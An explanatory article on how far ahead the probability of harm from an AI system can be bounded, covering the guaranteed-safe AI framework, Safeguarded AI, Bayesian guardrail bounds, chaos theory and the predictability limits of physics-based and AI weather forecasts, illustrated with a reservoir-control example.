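# How far ahead the probability of harm from an AI system can be bounded

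## What does it mean to bound the probability of harm over a period of time?

A harm bound is an upper limit on the probability that an AI system causes a defined harm within a stated time. Aircraft and nuclear plants already have to meet limits of this kind, and their builders must show that serious failures will be rare enough before operation begins. Some AI researchers want the same for advanced AI systems, ideally with a mathematical proof. Such a proof has to rely on a model of the system's environment, and these models generally forecast next week better than next year. Anyone who offers a harm bound therefore also has to say how far ahead it applies and why the model can be trusted over that period.

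### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave this family of proposals its name. Their complaint about current practice is that testers who find nothing dangerous may simply have looked in the wrong places. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges that engineers built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. (Both figures come with a period attached, which will matter shortly.)

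A guaranteed safe system, in their sense, has three parts besides the AI itself. The world model describes mathematically how the world responds to the AI's actions. The safety specification states, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. The verifier is an algorithm that works out how well the AI meets the specification if the world model is accurate, and it produces evidence that other people can check.

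A policy is a rule that turns everything the AI has observed and done so far into its next action, possibly with some randomness. The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a probability distribution over what happens next, or a set of such distributions. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system passes if the result falls in a permitted range. For a harm bound, the number is the probability of harm, and the permitted range is everything up to the risk that people have agreed to tolerate.

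In a hypothetical example, an AI controls water releases from a reservoir that protects a town from floods. It must leave room in the lake for storm water while keeping enough to supply the town in summer. Harm here means overtopping, when water runs over the top of the dam. The world model has to cover rainfall, the rivers that feed the lake, and the gates, including how they fail. The town tolerates a 1% chance of overtopping in ten years, or about 2.7 in a million per day if spread evenly over 3,650 days.

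### Why the period belongs in the bound

In symbols, a harm bound reads

P(harm within T) ≤ d.

P is the probability that the verifier calculates in the world model for one policy and one starting state. A different policy, or a lake that starts two metres higher, needs a new bound. "Harm" is an event that either happens or does not, so its definition must settle borderline cases in advance, such as whether a minute of spray over the crest counts. T is the safety horizon, the length of time the bound covers. The limit on the probability is d, a number between 0 and 1.

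Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme, describes the typical guarantee as a claim that if some condition A holds at time t0, then the probability that a condition B holds at a later time t1 lies in a certain range. To bound the probability that the dam overtops within T, B has to be "the dam has overtopped at some moment between t0 and t1". If B were "the water is above the crest at t1", the bound would leave out cases where the lake overtopped in March but was well below the crest by t1 in June.

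Why not leave T out and just call the controller 99% safe? Suppose that on each day, if the dam has held so far, it overtops with the same probability p. The chance that it survives n days is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the probability of harm within n days is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

However small p is, this creeps towards 1 as n grows.

| Risk per day | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
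|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 in a million | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6% | 31% | 97% | over 99.9% |

A daily risk of 1 in 10,000 is far too high for a dam, even though it sounds negligible, because the risk accumulates over the dam's lifetime. Larger risks accumulate much faster. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) note that a 10% chance of harm per action adds up to about 93% over the 25 actions in one run of their simulation.

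The total risk can stay low indefinitely only if the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough. If the chance of overtopping were 0.5% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total would never pass 1%, however long the dam stood. But this requires an argument for why the risk should fall so fast, when ageing could make the dam less safe. Without such an argument, a claim that the dam is "99% safe" is incomplete unless it states a period.

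The kind of evidence that can support the bound also depends on the period. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the simplest method, which is to run the system for a long time and count failures. If a car drives a million miles without the test driver having to step in, it probably fails less than once in a million miles, as long as driving conditions stay the same. But they may change, since human drivers might drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they are used to them. Dalrymple and colleagues say long-horizon guarantees are hard to get from testing because the situations a system meets drift away from those in the test, and powerful AI will itself create new ones.

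In the reservoir example, the town would need roughly 1.1 million days, or about 3,000 years, without an overtopping to be 95% confident from that record alone that the daily risk is below 2.7 in a million. No river stays the same for that long. A model-based proof is attractive because a world model can in principle represent changes such as new buildings upstream or heavier storms and predict their effects, but someone has to get the model right.

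### Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty

Nobody knows the right model of a river. Under Bayesian uncertainty, the modeller gives each candidate model a probability, updates them with new data, and ends with a single figure for the risk. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, the modeller has no basis for a single probability and works with a set or a range of them.

Whether the controller passes can depend on whether the town averages over models or requires the bound to hold under each one. Suppose three rainfall models fit the town's records about equally well and put the ten-year chance of overtopping at 0.2%, 0.9% and 3%. A Bayesian who finds the third model far-fetched on other grounds might give them weights of 70%, 25% and 5%. The weighted average is about 0.5%, so the controller passes. If the town doesn't trust those weights, it has to require the bound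 to hold under every model in the set, and the controller fails because the third model gives a 3% chance.

Dalrymple objects to always picking some weights, because many sets of possibilities have no natural probabilities, not even a neutral way to spread the probability evenly. Human choices are the obvious example. Suppose a second dam stands upstream, and its operator may open the gates at any hour for reasons of their own. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model list the things the operator might do, and that the verifier check the specification against each of them. Their framework allows both kinds of uncertainty in one model, so rainfall can have probabilities while the operator's possible actions are listed without them.

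The drawback of this caution is that each possibility the modeller adds to the set can raise the worst case but never lower it. If the set includes an operator who empties the whole upper lake in an hour, the bound may well be 1.

### Bounds that are true and useless

An upper bound d on the probability of harm over a period is valid if the true probability is no higher than d, and tight if d is not much higher than the true probability. Validity alone is easy to achieve, since a bound of 1 is valid for every AI system and every period.

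Suppose that the reservoir's true ten-year risk is 0.4%. A bound of 0.1% would be invalid and dangerous. A bound of 0.9% is valid, and tight enough for the town to approve the controller. A bound of 30% is also valid, but an unsafe controller could have received the same bound, so it doesn't help the town decide. A bound is vacuous when it is so close to 1, or so far above the tolerated risk, that it cannot support a decision. Whether a bound is vacuous therefore depends on the stakes, and a 5% bound that is vacuous for the dam might be good enough for a spam filter. A vacuous bound is not evidence of danger, since the controller with the 30% bound is safe by assumption.

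Bengio, Cohen and colleagues illustrate how a theorem can bound the probability of harm by imagining a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If that member is in the minority, the others could outweigh the correct forecast in an average. The highest forecast of harm cannot be lower than the correct one, so it is a valid upper bound. In practice, some theories are more plausible than others, and the bound has to take this into account.

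One result from Bengio and colleagues bounds the probability of harm by multiplying each theory's current plausibility by the probability of harm it predicts, taking the largest product, and dividing it by δ times the plausibility that the true theory had before any data came in. Here δ is the chance one accepts that the bound fails. If δ is 5% and the true theory's starting plausibility is 1 in 1,000, the divisor is 0.00005, so a largest product of 1 in 10,000 gives an upper limit of 2 on the probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues note that this bound can be well above 1, and they derive a stronger one that uses only the theories with enough plausibility relative to their rivals.

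In a toy game used to test the stronger bound, an agent chooses among ten options whose payoffs it has to learn, and the game "explodes" if a payoff exceeds a threshold. A guardrail blocks any option that looks too risky under the most pessimistic theory still being considered. When the guardrail considered many theories, it blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. When it considered few, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. Intermediate settings did about as well as simply averaging over the theories, sometimes a bit better and sometimes worse. The game is very small, but the trade-off does not seem specific to it, because the extra theories that protect against a wrong guess also inflate the bound.

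All of this assumes that the true theory is on the committee. If it is not, the bound can be false even when the proof is correct. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) study an AI that only predicts, and prove, under several assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous version of it. They measure danger by the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach from the available data, but acknowledge that these can differ from the true ones. They also exclude harms from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. In the town's case, records from four dry decades could lead such a reasoner to put the river's risk at 0.5% when it is really 3%. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model should include its own uncertainty, and they give a simple formula for how a chance of model error at each step weakens a guarantee.

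A longer safety horizon T makes it harder for the bound d to be both valid and useful. "Overtops within ten years" includes "overtops within one year", so the true probability can only rise with T, and a valid d has to rise with it. The tolerated risk may rise too (1% in ten years is about as strict as 0.1% in one year), so growth in d is a problem only when it outpaces growth in the tolerated risk. This can happen because the model's errors accumulate or because the set of possibilities widens with time.

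### Three lengths of time

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was the most ambitious attempt to put the framework into practice, and it sought guarantees over a limited period T from the start. Version 1.1 of the plan Dalrymple wrote as its director called for AI controllers with "finite-horizon safety guarantees" and a more cautious backup policy to take over when verification fails. The plan also steered applicants towards problems where small differences in initial conditions do not overwhelm predictions, which anticipates the objection from chaos.

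ARIA changed the programme in November 2025, when it called off its search for a team to do the machine-learning part. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI was gaining the necessary skills sooner than planned. His successor as director, Ammann, moved the £18 million meant for that work into tools for modelling and proof in *Safeguarded AI*, v2.0 (May 2026). Ammann also made cybersecurity the first priority, but kept water operations on the list of possible applications.

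"How far ahead?" can mean three different things here, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The safety horizon, T, is a choice. The town picks ten years because it wants protection for that long, and the verifier may or may not then find a useful bound for that period.

The predictability horizon is the lead time after which a forecast from present conditions does no better than the base rate, which is how often the event happens in the long run. Lead time is the gap between making a forecast and the moment it is about. The horizon depends on both the river and the best available forecasts of it. Today's weather charts help a lot in forecasting the inflow tomorrow, but they don't help for a given day next spring. For that day, the forecaster can only report how often the river floods in spring.

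At each check, someone measures the lake, compares the world with the model and renews the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running an AI for a limited time and letting it continue only if it passes verification again; otherwise it shuts down or moves to a safe mode. Each proof then has to cover a shorter period, which makes it easier to find. The interval between checks must not be longer than the period each proof covers, or the dam will operate without a guarantee from the time one proof expires until the next check.

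For the reservoir, these might be ten years, a week or two, and one day. The town asks for a guarantee that lasts hundreds of times longer than anyone can forecast the inflow. That may be reasonable, because bounding the probability of a flood doesn't require predicting when it will come.

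## Why do small errors limit how far ahead a system can be forecast?

In the reservoir example, inflow forecasts stop being useful after a week or two. One reason is that nobody can measure today's atmosphere exactly, and errors in weather forecasts grow. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied systems whose present state fixes their whole future. He showed that errors must grow in a similar way in any such system that stays within limits and never repeats itself. His main example was three equations for a layer of fluid heated from below.

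Temperatures and winds stay within limits, so the atmosphere eventually comes back very close to a state it has been in before. If nearly identical states always stayed close together, it would then follow almost the same course as before and keep repeating itself. A system that never repeats must therefore have nearly identical states that lead to very different futures. Lorenz concluded that if there is any error in observing the present, an acceptable forecast of the distant future may well be impossible.

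Lorenz (1982) noted that the atmosphere's lack of repetition proves it is unstable but does not show how far ahead the uncertainty becomes large. That depends on how fast errors grow.

### The logarithmic horizon

In a chaotic system, a small difference between two states grows roughly like compound interest:

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt).

Here δ₀ is the starting difference between two nearly identical states, δ(t) is their difference after time t, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which they drift apart. The exact value of λ is the limit of (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀) as δ₀ approaches zero and then t approaches infinity. If λ is positive, the system is chaotic.

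Now let Δ be the largest error that the forecast's users can tolerate. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the time at which the forecast stops being good enough:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Suppose the dam's operators can use a forecast if it locates a storm's centre to within 100 km, and errors in the forecast position double every two days. The doubling time is ln 2/λ, so λ is about 0.35 per day.

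| Error in today's position | Forecast stays useful for |
|---|---|
| 10 km | 6.6 days |
| 1 km | 13.3 days |
| 100 m | 19.9 days |
| 10 m | 26.6 days |

The forecast horizon depends far more on how fast errors grow than on how good the instruments are. Each tenfold improvement in measurement adds 6.6 days. Reducing the error a thousandfold, from 10 km to 10 m, would probably be enormously expensive and would make the useful forecast only four times as long. If errors doubled every four days instead of two, every figure in the right-hand column would double without any improvement in measurement.

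The formula has two weaknesses. First, λ is an average, and some states are much easier to forecast from than others. In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, Palmer (2024) follows a small ring of starting states through Lorenz's three equations. From one starting place the ring does not grow at all, while from another it soon spreads over both halves of the range of possible states. Weather services detect the difference by running a set of forecasts, typically 50, from slightly different starting states and comparing how far they spread.

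Second, the error grows exponentially only while it is small. Eventually the forecast differs from the real weather as much as two randomly chosen days differ from each other, and the error stops growing. By then the forecast has reached the predictability horizon and is no more useful than the base rate.

### A ceiling that better measurement cannot raise

In the table, each tenfold reduction in the initial error adds 6.6 days to the forecast horizon, so the horizon can grow without limit, though each reduction may be hard to achieve. Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere could have a fixed limit. He proposed that in a flow with motions of many sizes, two nearly identical states become as different as two random ones within a finite time, and that making the initial error smaller does not lengthen that time.

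Palmer explains the idea with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and ignores everything smaller than a box. Suppose its forecasts are good for seven days. A bigger computer can halve the size of the boxes, so the model includes smaller, quicker motions, but errors in those motions grow faster. If errors grow twice as fast with each halving, the first halving adds 3.5 days to the forecast and the second adds 1.75. The total never passes 14 days, however many times the boxes are halved.

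The factor of a half is only for illustration. The real factor depends on how fast eddies of each size turn over. Physicists describe this with an energy spectrum, which gives the kinetic energy at each wavenumber k (a larger k means smaller eddies). In three-dimensional turbulence the energy falls off as k^(−5/3), and Palmer's *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* derives the ceiling from this as follows.

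The energy of eddies around wavenumber k is roughly proportional to k times k^(−5/3), or k^(−2/3). Their speed is proportional to the square root of their energy, so it scales as k^(−1/3). An eddy's turnover time is its size divided by its speed, so it scales as k^(−1) divided by k^(−1/3), or k^(−2/3). Halving an eddy's size doubles k, which multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

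The next step is an assumption, though a plausible one. An error in eddies of one size spoils the forecast for eddies twice as large after about one turnover time of the larger ones. If τ is the turnover time of the largest eddies, an error that starts in extremely small eddies reaches the largest after

τ (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = τ / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 τ.

Small eddies hardly add anything to this sum because they pass their errors on so quickly.

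A steeper spectrum changes the result. *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024) gives Lorenz's general rule that the turnover time varies as k^((n−3)/2) for a spectrum k^(−n).

For n = 5/3, this gives the k^(−2/3) found above. For n = 3, the exponent is zero, so eddies of every size take the same time to turn over, and each halving adds the same amount of forecast time.

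The two columns on the right show how long errors take to reach the largest eddies, which are 1,000 km across. The unit is the turnover time of those eddies.

| Size of the eddies where errors start | k^(−5/3) spectrum | k^(−3) spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| 500 km (1 halving) | 1.0 | 1 |
| 31 km (5 halvings) | 2.4 | 5 |
| 1 km (10 halvings) | 2.68 | 10 |
| 1 m (20 halvings) | 2.70 | 20 |

With the shallower spectrum, measuring every eddy down to a metre instead of a kilometre would barely extend the forecast. With the steeper spectrum, which is typical of two-dimensional turbulence, the logarithmic rule applies again. Reducing the initial error always extends the forecast, but each equal extension requires dividing the error by the same factor. Snyder (2004), in *On the predictability of flows with many scales*, likewise reports that predictability seems to have an intrinsic limit in three dimensions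 but not in two.

The atmosphere's energy spectrum is steep at wavelengths above about 400 km and shallow below (Durran and Gingrich, 2014, *Atmospheric Predictability*). The smaller motions therefore limit how far ahead the weather can be forecast, because their errors go on to disturb the large weather systems.

Lorenz's calculation combined equations for two-dimensional flow with the k^(−5/3) spectrum, which such flow does not produce. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, call this the primary objection to the model. They repeated the calculation with equations that do produce that spectrum, and errors spread in much the same way. The spectrum mattered more than the choice of equations, so Lorenz's conclusion still holds despite the objection.

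A turbulent flow still has a Lyapunov exponent, but it describes the smallest eddies, where errors grow fastest. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, consider a wind of 10 metres per second and eddies a kilometre across. On their scaling rules, the large eddies turn over in 100 seconds and the smallest in about three thousandths of a second. By the logarithmic formula, extending the forecast by another 100 seconds would require dividing the initial error by a number with more than 13,000 digits. The random motion of molecules would disturb the flow by far more than the remaining error. When Valadão and colleagues simulated two copies of a simplified turbulent flow with identical starting states but different molecular noise, the copies still drifted apart.

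### Two butterfly effects

"Butterfly effect" can refer to either of Lorenz's results. In popular use it usually means the sensitivity he described in 1963, where a smaller initial error always allows a longer forecast. *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) uses its title to mean the finite barrier he described in 1969. Palmer points out that Lorenz's 1972 talk, which asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, was about the later result. The three equations of 1963 cannot be used to study that question, because they do not describe how motions of different sizes affect one another.

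The evidence for the stronger effect is good but incomplete. Palmer and his co-authors wrote in 2014 that nobody had settled whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, have such a barrier. They took weather models and past forecasts as evidence that the atmosphere behaves as if it had one, for errors that are small compared with weather systems but large compared with the scales where viscosity becomes important. They also found that the effect comes and goes, and that forecasters can anticipate it by running sets of forecasts from slightly different starting states.

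In a reply to Palmer printed in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, Pielke, Shen and Zeng conclude that an actual butterfly cannot cause a tornado, because friction between molecules destroys so small a disturbance. In the simplified flow that Valadão and colleagues studied, viscosity first shrank a tiny disturbance, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, but the disturbance then began to grow exponentially. In real air, it might by that point be indistinguishable from molecular noise. Neither result makes long forecasts possible, because they also contain much larger errors.

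### Errors in the large scales

Durran and Gingrich think attention to butterflies has misled people about where forecast errors come from. They draw on a part of Lorenz's 1969 paper that most later researchers overlooked. In his famous experiment, Lorenz put a small error into only the very small eddies. In another, he put an error of the same absolute size into the largest eddies, and predictability disappeared just as fast.

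Errors spread from large scales to small ones as well as from small to large, and they do so very quickly. A slight error in a large weather system soon produces errors in the small eddies. These errors grow as large as they can and then spread to larger eddies. Large eddies contain far more energy than small ones, so an error that ruins the small eddies amounts to a tiny fraction of the large eddies' energy. Measured by energy, a 100% error at a wavelength of 10 km does about as much damage as a 0.2% error at 400 km. Durran and Gingrich imagine butterflies all over the world flapping in coordination, enough to produce a 100% error at 10 cm. An error of a billionth of a percent at 400 km would have roughly the same effect.

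They tested this in an improved version of Lorenz's model by removing part of the initial error. Removing the error at wavelengths below 400 km made virtually no difference from six hours onwards. Removing the error above 400 km instead made errors at a wavelength of about 100 km take roughly three times as long to reach the same level. The full model also matched the error growth in a detailed simulation of an American winter storm surprisingly well, given that it has only 24 wavelengths. The model leaves out thunderclouds and the instability that creates large storms, but Durran and Weyn (2016) reached similar conclusions with a much more complete model of thunderstorms and squall lines.

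Even if forecasters removed nearly all the error from the large scales, errors at the small scales would still limit how far ahead they could forecast. No forecaster is close to doing that, so for now, better measurements of large weather systems should help more than measurements of ever smaller eddies.

### Intrinsic and practical limits

The practical limit is how far ahead forecasters can predict with the models and measurements they have. The intrinsic limit is how far ahead they could predict if both were nearly perfect. Skill scores for real forecasts measure only the practical limit. To estimate the intrinsic limit, researchers usually run a model twice from almost identical states, treat one run as the truth, and measure how long the other stays close to it.

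The familiar two-week limit came from such an estimate. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Later experiments of this type gave limits of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

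These experiments deliberately leave out model error, the part of a forecast's error that comes from wrong rules. Real forecasts have both kinds, and the two compound each other. In a simple case, a model with the wrong rules adds a fresh error of ε per day, and all existing errors grow at the rate λ. After time t the total is

δ₀ e^(λt) + (ε/λ)(e^(λt) − 1).

In the storm example, errors double every two days and the forecast is useful until its error reaches 100 km. With a perfect model and an initial error of 1 km, that takes 13.3 days. If the model also adds 1 km of error per day, the forecast is useful for only about 9.5 days. With the same model error, perfect measurements would extend this only to 10.3 days, because the model's own errors start growing on the first day. *Living with the butterfly effect* (Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe, 2015) describes the same interaction in weather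 forecasting, where a less accurate model loses the information in the initial state sooner.

In practice, errors in the starting state are hard to separate from errors in the model. Vonich and Hakim used the weather that followed to search for better starting states for 732 forecasts from 2020 by GraphCast, a weather model that learned from past data. These starting states cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of forecasts with a longer search, some skill lasted for 33 days. But the same starting states cut the error of another learned model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%. Much of the adjustment had apparently compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes, and Vonich and Hakim accept that it corrected both kinds of error.

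Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the search required knowing the outcome. They also may not reveal the atmosphere's intrinsic limit. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that learned weather models are chaotic but lack the stronger butterfly effect, because their training data leave out small, fast motions. These models therefore cannot show how soon such motions would ruin a forecast.

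### Systems that are not chaotic

In many systems, small errors don't limit how far ahead we can forecast. Lorenz's 1963 paper describes experiments with a rotating basin of water, heated near the rim and cooled near the centre. Depending on the conditions, the flow is steady, forms regular waves, or becomes irregular. His argument for instability applies only to the irregular flow, because the other two repeat.

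Errors can also grow at a constant rate. A clock that gains one second a day is a minute fast after 60 days, and a clock ten times as accurate takes 600 days to be off by that much. A tenfold improvement in accuracy therefore makes the horizon ten times longer, whereas in the storm example it added only 6.6 days.

In other systems errors shrink, and the Lyapunov exponent is negative. Suppose the reservoir drains through a fixed overflow. The reservoir drains faster when its level is higher, so if the operators misjudge today's level by 20 cm, the true and predicted levels converge. If the gap halves every two days, less than 2 mm of it remains after two weeks. Model error doesn't compound either. If the model adds 1 cm of error per day, the total error levels off at about 3 cm, however far ahead the operators forecast.

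That holds only if they know how much water will flow in. In a long dry season they more or less know this, so they can forecast the level months ahead. In the wet season, their forecast of the level is only as good as their forecast of the rain.

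## How far ahead do weather forecasts keep their skill?

Weather forecasting provides the best measurements of how forecasts get worse with lead time, because forecasters issue new forecasts every day and soon learn how accurate they were. Forecasts of where large high- and low-pressure systems will be currently stay useful for about ten days, though that figure depends on what counts as useful.

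### The anomaly correlation coefficient

Anyone can predict that January will be colder than July, so a measure of skill should give no credit for it. Forecasters therefore subtract the average for the place and time of year and look only at the difference, or anomaly. If the average for a March day is 8°C and the forecast is 12°C, the forecast anomaly is +4°C. The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) measures how well a map of forecast anomalies matches the map of observed ones:

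ACC = Σfa / √(Σf² × Σa²).

Here f and a are the forecast and observed anomalies at one point, and the sums run over the whole map, with each point weighted by the area it represents. The ACC is 1 if the patterns match perfectly and 0 if they are uncorrelated. Forecasters usually compute it for the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5.5 km up, where large weather systems show clearly.

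The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) considers the forecast positions of large weather systems useful until the ACC drops below 0.6. This threshold comes from experience, according to an older guide from ECMWF (2015), but 0.5 has a mathematical meaning. If forecast and observed anomalies have the same typical size A, the mean squared error is

A² + A² − 2A² × ACC = 2A²(1 − ACC).

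Always predicting the average for the time of year (the base rate) gives a mean squared error of A². A weather forecast has the same error when its ACC is 0.5, and a larger error when its ACC is lower.

The forecast still contains information. Multiplying every forecast anomaly by the ACC moves the forecast towards the average and reduces the mean squared error to A²(1 − ACC²). The table gives typical errors as multiples of A.

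| ACC | Forecast as issued | Forecast moved towards the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

The adjusted forecast beats the base rate until the ACC reaches zero, so the predictability horizon comes later than the day the ACC falls to 0.6. However, forecasts close to the horizon are of little use to most users.

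Averaging an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, has a similar effect because it keeps what the forecasts agree on and blurs the rest. At ECMWF, the ACC of a single forecast from the best estimate of the starting state typically falls to 0.6 after eight or nine days, while the ACC of the ensemble average takes about ten days to fall that far.

### The two-week limit

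According to *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024), Charney and colleagues based their two-week limit on a five-day error-doubling time from the Mintz–Arakawa model, an early computer model of the atmosphere, but meteorologists have usually credited the limit to Lorenz's 1969 work.

The limit set by error doubling depends on the size of the starting errors, while Lorenz's ceiling stays in place however small they are. If errors double every five days, they grow about sevenfold in two weeks, so a forecast would lose all its skill in that time only if its errors started at about a seventh of their maximum size. Smaller starting errors would give a longer forecast.

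Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) looked for a limit on how far ahead weather can be usefully forecast in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, using ECMWF's model, which then had a 9 km grid. From each of six start dates, they ran ten forecasts with starting errors of the usual size and ten with errors a tenth as large. They concluded that the smaller errors would extend useful forecasts by up to five days, to about 15 days.

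One of the 15-day forecasts in "What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?" missed a cold spell in northern Europe in January 2016. Another, from an almost identical starting state, predicted slightly above-normal temperatures there and extreme cold over most of the United States. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the study's method and experiments, which led to *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020).

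Actual forecasts have been approaching this limit slowly. Zhang and colleagues estimated that forecasts were useful up to about ten days ahead at the time of their study, compared with about seven days thirty years earlier.

### Forecasts from AI models

In 2025, ECMWF began issuing forecasts from AIFS, an AI model trained on past weather. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% smaller than those of the physics-based model for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. Its rain forecasts are as accurate as physics-based forecasts issued up to a day later. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), a paper on Google's latest weather model, calls the gap between ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and the AI models "generally quite large". The advantage is less clear several weeks ahead, where *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports that a version of ECMWF's AI model built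 for that range is roughly level with the physics-based one in the Northern Hemisphere.

Forecasts of hurricane tracks have improved too. Zhang and colleagues noted that the US National Hurricane Center's track forecasts had been gaining almost a day of lead time per decade. ECMWF now finds AIFS substantially better than the physics-based model at predicting tropical cyclone tracks.

All these gains fall within the two-week limit, and they come from better models rather than from a way round chaos.

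### Month-long forecasts made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit itself by searching for starting states that would improve GraphCast's forecasts. They began each forecast from a standard reconstruction of the weather on the starting day and compared the result with the actual weather. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could trace the error back through every six-hour step and calculate which small changes to the starting state would reduce it. They repeated this hundreds of times for each forecast, first fitting two days of weather, then adding three days at a time.

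In the main set of 732 forecasts, they fitted 14 days of weather for each one. Every forecast improved, by at least 77% at ten days. The average improvement of 86% is in squared error, so a typical error shrank by a little over 60%. For 61 of the start times, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days. These forecasts kept some detectable skill for 33 days, but their ACC stayed above 0.6 for only 27.5 days.

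The 27.5 days of useful skill fall within the 32 days that the search was fitting, so the score measures how closely GraphCast can follow weather that is already known. The result is still surprising, because the search could adjust only the starting state, which contains about 1.6% as many numbers as the month of weather it had to match. When Vonich and Hakim fitted only 14 days, errors began to grow at the usual rate after day 14, and the advantage was gone by about day 30.

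Without knowing the outcome, forecasters probably could not have identified these starting states from today's observations, because Vonich and Hakim's corrections were about as large as the usual errors in estimating the starting state. Adding the average of all the corrections to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2%, so almost all the benefit came from corrections specific to each date.

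Pangu-Weather's gain from the same starting states peaked at four days, when it was 21% compared with GraphCast's 62%, and some of its forecasts got worse. An earlier study by Vonich and Hakim of a single 2021 heatwave had found similar gains in both models and suggested that model error mattered little, but the larger sample reversed that conclusion. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Pangu-Weather, which accepts only one of the two weather states that GraphCast starts from and ignores some of the corrected variables.

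### The missing butterfly effect

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, gave an AI model tiny starting errors and found that the errors grew far too slowly. If real errors grew that slowly, better measurements could extend weather forecasts indefinitely. With starting errors as large as those in real forecasts, the model behaved much like a physics-based one.

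In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig repeated the test with six AI models and ICON, a German physics-based model. They made the starting errors a thousandth of their usual size. In the most detailed version of ICON, the energy of the differences between forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where it was raining.

None of the AI models reproduced this properly. Pangu-Weather and the much larger Aurora showed no rapid growth. GraphCast and some others did, but the growth came from numerical noise, probably due to rounding on graphics processors. In two models, the growth disappeared when Selz and Craig used ordinary processors. All the tests covered the whole globe but started from the same day in June 2021.

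Selz and Craig then varied the starting error from its usual size down to a thousandth of that. They counted a forecast as useful until the ensemble's spread reached a quarter of its maximum, so their forecast horizons are not directly comparable with Zhang's 15 days. In ICON, the horizon lengthened steadily until the error was about a tenth of its usual size, then levelled off at 12 to 13 days. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, it kept lengthening steadily down to the smallest errors.

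Newer AI models generate ensembles and learn how widely the forecasts should spread. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, again from a single start date. At wavelengths of about 400 km, three had about the right spread from the start. The fourth started with less than a tenth of that spread and never reached it. A model can therefore learn the right spread for ordinary forecasts without learning how tiny errors grow.

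Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing growth to coarse training data, and they think the same coarseness helps explain why the models are so accurate. They tested the idea on a simple system devised by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained some networks on all the variables and others on only the slow ones, and also varied the time between the training states.

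A network given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them with errors about seven times smaller than a network given all the variables. The first network had learned the average effect of the fast variables without forecasting each one. But small errors in its slow variables also grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. The second network reproduced the true system's rapid error growth but forecast badly.

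Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. It has four separate networks, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Used alone, the 24-hour network kept its ACC above 0.6 for 9.3 days, while the 1-hour network did so for only 2.0 days. Tiny errors grew slowly in the 24-hour network and fast in the 1-hour network.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with Lorenz's system. The 1-hour network must run 24 times to forecast one day, so its own errors have more chances to build up, and its designers meant it only to fill gaps between longer steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found unphysical behaviour near the poles, and they do not claim that the fast growth is the real butterfly effect.

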